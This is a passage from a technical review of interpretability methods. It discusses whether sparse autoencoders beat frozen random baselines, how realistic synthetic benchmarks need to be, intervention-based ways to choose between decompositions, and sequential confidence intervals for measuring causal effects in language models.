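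### Dictionaries frozen at random values

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting what an SAE can learn.

In the Frozen Decoder, the atoms keep their random starting values, and training updates only the encoder and biases. The starting atoms have the same covariance as the activations, so they already tend to point in directions where the activations vary most. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the threshold at which each latent fires and the atom it contributes.

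The paper's main result is that these baselines match fully trained SAEs in label score (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baselines' label and editing scores come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but their probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

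| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Guessing, or no edit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The last row helps interpret the editing scores. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the network's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target and leaving everything else alone, so an edit that does nothing gets about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder keeps only a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over this baseline, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder keeps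 all of it.

On Llama-3-8B, the editing test barely distinguished between SAEs. One frozen SAE failed completely, explaining 0% of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE.

The claim that frozen SAEs "match" trained ones also needs caution because it rests on only three seeds. For one-latent probing, the trained SAE leads the Frozen Decoder by 0.029, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the data are compatible with no difference or with a gap of eight percentage points. Across all the layers, models and baselines in the study's main tables, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Trained SAEs therefore usually beat frozen ones, though the gap is often disappointingly small.

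TopK, the best architecture on synthetic data, had no special advantage here. Its frozen versions also stayed close to the fully trained SAE.

### How much a soft-frozen dictionary can learn

The obvious objection to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which gave the most striking results, is that it isn't random. A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is its random start and $u$ is a feature at right angles to $r$, the atom can become

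$$D = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is an enormous amount of alignment.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any soft-frozen atom can point exactly at a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation is right, but a latent doesn't need perfect alignment to be useful. They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, the share of variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, while the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. Even this limit allows an atom to reach a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

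A second problem is that both decoder baselines still train the encoder. Labels and probing depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. A trained encoder can detect French text regardless of which atom the latent adds to the reconstruction. Only the Frozen Encoder baseline tests whether learned firing patterns matter, and for label scores they clearly do. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

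An observation about ordinary training motivated the soft-frozen baseline. After 5% of the training steps, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its atoms were still close to their random starts. Korznikov and colleagues propose that SAEs may reconstruct well by slightly adjusting random directions, without discovering features. This is plausible early in training, and Liu also found that reconstruction settles long before the atoms do, but it describes many finished SAEs poorly. If two runs with different random starts learned atoms of the form $0.8r + 0.6u$ for the same feature $u$, the two atoms would have a cosine of only $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Song and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.79 between TopK runs on Gemma-2-2B, so those atoms must have moved much further. Larger dictionaries may still contain many atoms that never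 moved far.

### How realistic synthetic data must be

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because real features, unlike theirs, are not independent. But their data also had unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is closer to a language model in several ways. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 are active at a time, or one for every 23 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to trees in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its more general parent, such as "dog", is active.

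The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, to reflect that a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. Matryoshka SAEs performed best, detecting their features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on labelled activations reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

On the same benchmark, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five types tested but recovered features poorly, a failure that would be hard to see in a real network. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features even less well. A more powerful encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction.

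Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bar, because an SAE that fails when features are linear directions by construction is very unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument holds only if the synthetic data are easier in every respect that matters, which nobody can check. As they acknowledge, no one knows how many features a language model has or how strongly those features overlap and correlate, and real networks may have structure no one has thought to include. The benchmark reproduces several patterns seen in real SAEs, including the good probing results and poor reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. This is encouraging, but different data could produce the same patterns.

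Two studies using the same synthetic data, SynthSAEBench, reached different conclusions about Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka best at recovery, though they didn't test plain TopK. Among the four types of SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested, Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery, so neither ranking reflects the architectures alone.

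Synthetic data can't be matched to the unknown properties of a language model, so it is sensible to vary those properties in the data and keep the conclusions that hold across versions. The contrast between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies, strengths and tree depth. Other conclusions depend more on how the data is generated. In a later audit of SAE benchmarks, Chanin found that the rank correlation between the spurious correlation removal score and true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable versions of the synthetic data.

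### Meaningless features or insensitive metrics

The small gaps between trained and frozen SAEs could mean either that trained SAEs find features little better than random directions, or that the tests can't distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one. We can't determine which from random baselines alone, because they only show how a bad dictionary scores, and we also need to know how a perfect one scores.

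Chanin's audit, which cites the frozen baselines as a reason for concern, uses synthetic data for which the true atoms are known. He built an SAE with the true atoms and exact codes and compared it with 35 trained SAEs. On the spurious correlation removal metric, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the trained ones. When 500 latents were removed instead of ten, the score correlated negatively with true recovery ($-0.64$), and on a real network it fell as training progressed.

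A half-recovered dictionary and a perfect one would look the same when probed with 16 latents. Nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy on this test, although the average cosine between their atoms and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with a single latent tracked recovery better, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The narrow gap that Korznikov and colleagues found on one-latent probing is therefore harder to attribute to the test, though it is within the noise of a single evaluation. Label scores and causal editing need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features.

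The evidence suggests that trained features appear no better than random ones mainly because the metrics are insensitive. Trained SAEs reconstruct better in every comparison, many of their atoms reappear across seeds, and their latents become less tied to single words in later layers. These results don't prove that the features are the network's own variables, because absorbed or merged features would pass the same checks. The synthetic results also suggest that SAEs miss many rare features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs.

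They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three frozen baselines on the same data, use several seeds and report the gap on each metric separately. The same comparison helps evaluate a claim about one latent. A label score of 0.90 is weak evidence that the network learned the concept if latents from random networks often score 0.88, and much stronger evidence if they rarely exceed 0.60.

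## Using interventions to choose between decompositions

Controls can expose a dictionary that is no better than random, but they can't choose between two dictionaries that fit equally well. For example, one dictionary might have atoms for French, $(1,0)$, and medical text, $(0,1)$, while another rotates these into "French plus medical" and "French minus medical". Suppose later layers use the first coordinate to pick the language of the next word and the second to pick its topic. In a French medical text, removing the French atom changes only the language, whereas removing "French plus medical" changes both the language and the topic. This result favours the first dictionary if we assume that each feature should have one kind of effect. Researchers can look for such evidence by training SAEs on the network's output, by comparing inputs that differ in a few concepts, or by changing activations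 directly.

### Training on the network's output

An ordinary SAE tries to reconstruct everything that varies in the activations, including variation that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead passed the SAE's output $\hat x$ through the rest of the network and compared the resulting predictions $\hat y$ with the original ones, $y$:

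$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \lambda\sum_j z_j.$$

Training changes only the SAE. A second version also penalises the squared error that the replacement causes in the activations of every later layer. The table compares three SAEs for GPT-2 that worsen its predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
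|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The purely end-to-end SAE needed the fewest active latents, but a second seed gave quite different features. To see how this can happen, suppose the activation is always $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and later layers output the larger coordinate. With atoms of length 1, an ordinary SAE learns the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and uses a coefficient of $\sqrt2$. An end-to-end SAE can produce the right output with either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ and a coefficient of 1. Both have the same penalty, which is lower than that of the direction in which the activations vary, so which one the SAE learns depends on the seed.

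Matching later layers discourages this, because the residual stream carries any error in the activation forward. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained this way had similar features across two seeds, as ordinary SAEs did. But later studies with more seeds found that ordinary SAEs can share fewer than half their features, so being as stable as ordinary SAEs is a modest standard. End-to-end training also took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

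### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts

If two texts have activations $x = Dz$ and $x' = Dz'$, then

$$x' - x = D(z' - z),$$

and every concept that stays the same cancels. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, trained SAEs on these differences while limiting the average number of nonzero coefficients. Nobody has to label which concepts changed. They prove that, with unlimited data, this recovers the directions of the varying concepts up to order and scale, under these conditions:

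- concepts affect the activations linearly;
- the directions of all concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent;
- the observed changes span all of those concepts;
- for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed between them change every other varying concept;
- whenever a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes have a continuous distribution;
- the SAE has one latent per varying concept, and the limit equals the true average number of changes.

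The first three conditions determine the directions only up to a linear map, so each learned direction could still change every concept at once. The limit on nonzero coefficients rules out such mixtures without requiring pairs that change only one concept. For example, if the concepts are language, tense and formality, and every pair changes two of them, the fourth condition holds unless language and formality always change together.

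The second condition requires that the varying concepts not outnumber the dimensions, though the network may represent many other concepts that cancel. The choice of pairs therefore matters. Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can sample any two prompts from a dataset, but two unrelated web pages differ in so many ways that the varying concepts could easily outnumber the dimensions.

The continuity condition is also hard to meet, because many concepts are either present or absent. Suppose two such concepts can each change by $+1$ or $-1$, and that 30% of pairs change one concept and 70% change both. Using the true directions takes an average of $0.3\times1 + 0.7\times2 = 1.7$ nonzero coefficients per pair. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, pairs that change both concepts need one coefficient and pairs that change one concept need two, so the average falls to $0.3\times2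 + 0.7\times1 = 1.3$ and the sparsest answer is wrong.

Joshi and colleagues tested their SAE on Gemma-2-2B by measuring how well its latents correlated with concept labels. With two correlated concepts, their SAE scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for a Gemma Scope SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe trained on labels. But each pair in that dataset changed only one concept. When pairs could change two, their SAE scored 0.89 and the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.84. On real prompts about refusing requests, the two SAEs scored 0.62 and 0.61, while the probe scored 0.90. Adding latents beyond the number of varying concepts substantially lowered the correlations but made steering more accurate, so accurate steering doesn't prove that a method has identified the concepts.

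### When removing a direction changes nothing

A researcher can also test a latent directly by subtracting its contribution $z_jD_j$ from the activation, or by adding it to a run where the latent is absent. This helps choose between dictionaries only if they imply different results. If the output is a linear function $w^\top x$, removing latent $j$ lowers the output by $z_jw^\top D_j$. These effects sum to $w^\top x$ for every dictionary that reconstructs $x$ exactly, so the predictions from all of these dictionaries are correct. Even dictionaries whose atoms stay close to random vectors can score well on causal editing.

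Redundancy creates another problem. In the network that outputs the larger of two coordinates, each direction is enough to produce the behaviour:

| Experiment | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $(1,1)$ | 1 |
| Remove the first direction | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| Remove the second direction | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Remove both | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| Add only the first to $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Add only the second to $(0,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |

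When two directions are redundant, removing only one suggests that it doesn't matter, while adding only that one suggests that it explains everything. An explanation that uses only the first direction gets exactly the same scores as one that uses only the second. Removing both directions reveals the redundancy.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites cases in which ablating part of a language model changed little because other parts compensated. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many predictive explanations fit the same data. Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting the explanations they allow, for instance to sparse ones. Overdetermination requires more varied interventions, which quickly take a lot of computation. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs to remove, and removing pairs may not be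 enough because some behaviours may have three or more sufficient causes.

### Incompatible explanations that pass causal tests

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the surviving explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps.

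In one of two searches, the researchers looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR after the rest is removed. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to assign logic gates to its neurons.

The other was to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. To test a set of neurons, they copied its activations from a run on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 assignments of neurons to intermediate values that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

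As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a redundant network may contain both copies. The finding that two different algorithms passed the same test is more troubling. The networks are also tiny, and training one to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models perform many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations in a similar way. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects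 the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

Evidence from language models is less direct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated a search for circuits on bootstrap samples of the data. Across three models and three tasks, two circuits found for the same model and task shared, on average, 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. Several equally valid circuits could produce this variation, but so could sampling noise and errors in the fast approximation used to measure effects.

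### Stating which effect to measure

An experiment that can't single out one explanation may still measure a useful effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by writing the effect as an average over a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a stated distribution $\Pi$ of interventions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mathcal{D},\ I\sim\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big], \qquad 0 \le Y \le 1.$$

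For example, suppose a network gives the right answer on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. Copying part of the clean activation into the corrupted run gives the score

$$Y = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

clipped to lie between 0 and 1, where $g$ measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer. A score of 1 means that the copied part fully restores the behaviour.

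The input distribution matters because effects vary from input to input. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that in GPT-2, the effect of a typical connection had a standard deviation of about half its mean, even among inputs for the same task. Averaging over 100 independent inputs would then leave a standard error of about 5% of the mean.

The choice of interventions can matter even more. Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped in activations from other images and checked whether the original and compressed networks still agreed. For one compression method, they agreed 98% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%, so the agreement rate is hard to interpret without the swap probability.

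### Intervals that stay valid under repeated checking

With a fixed number $n$ of independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval for $\theta$ with half-width $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ and error probability at most $\delta$. With 1,000 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the half-width is 0.043. This guarantee fails if the experimenter checks the result repeatedly and stops as soon as it looks good, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss $\theta$.

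A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Since the intervals are all correct simultaneously with high probability, the experimenter can stop at any time. The simplest version applies Hoeffding's inequality at every $n$ with a smaller error allowance, $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, so that the allowances add up to $\delta$. After 1,000 trials, the half-width is 0.095, more than twice as large as before.

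Asiaee gets much narrower intervals with a betting method. For each candidate value $m$ of the effect, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets that $m$ is wrong. After $n$ trials, the gambler has

$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t(Y_t - m)\big),$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier trials. If $m$ is the true effect, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is at most 5%. The 95% interval therefore contains the values of $m$ against which the gambler has not reached 20 euros.

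This works especially well when the scores vary little. Suppose every trial scores 1 and we want to rule out $m = 0.9$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, each trial multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 trials are enough, compared with 889 for the simple sequence.

Asiaee reports that betting reduced the number of trials by a factor of 10 to 30. The table shows some of the results.

| Claim | Estimated value | Trials, simple sequence | Trials, betting | Saving |
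|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed digit classifier agrees at least 90% of the time | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 18-fold |
| Another compressed version agrees at least 95% of the time | 0.984 | 9,849 | 342 | 29-fold |
| 13 attention heads in GPT-2 recover at least 90% of a behaviour | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 18-fold |

The savings are measured against the simple confidence sequence, which is very cautious, rather than an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size. They also come from effects that are close to 1 and vary little. Scores split evenly between 0 and 1 would leave much less room for improvement.

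To test the guarantee, Asiaee checked the intervals after every ten trials and stopped the first time they excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true effect in 96.6% of 500 repetitions.

Experimenters may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. They can do this without changing the estimand by multiplying each score by the intervention's probability under $\Pi$ and dividing by its probability under the new sampling rule. In Asiaee's comparisons, sampling directly from $\Pi$ still had the lowest median number of trials, both to confirm high agreement and to detect low agreement.

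Choosing the best of many latents requires a further correction. With 16,384 candidates, a Bonferroni correction raises the gambler's target from 20 euros to about 328,000. In the example with perfect scores, reaching the higher target takes 261 trials per latent instead of 62.

### Precise effects of directions that aren't unique

Several explanations can have the same effect, even when the interval around that effect is narrow. Asiaee makes this distinction by describing the method as a solution to estimation and not to identification. In the GPT-2 experiment, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 attention heads all passed a test for recovering at least 95% of the same behaviour, so passing the test couldn't show which heads the network needs.

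The same applies to directions. Suppose the later layers respond only to an activation's first coordinate. Adding $(1,0)$ or $(1,3)$ then has the same effect on the output for every input, although the two directions are about 72 degrees apart. More trials would narrow the intervals for both effects around the same value. A researcher would need other evidence to choose between the directions, such as the change in activation between paired inputs that differ only in the concept.
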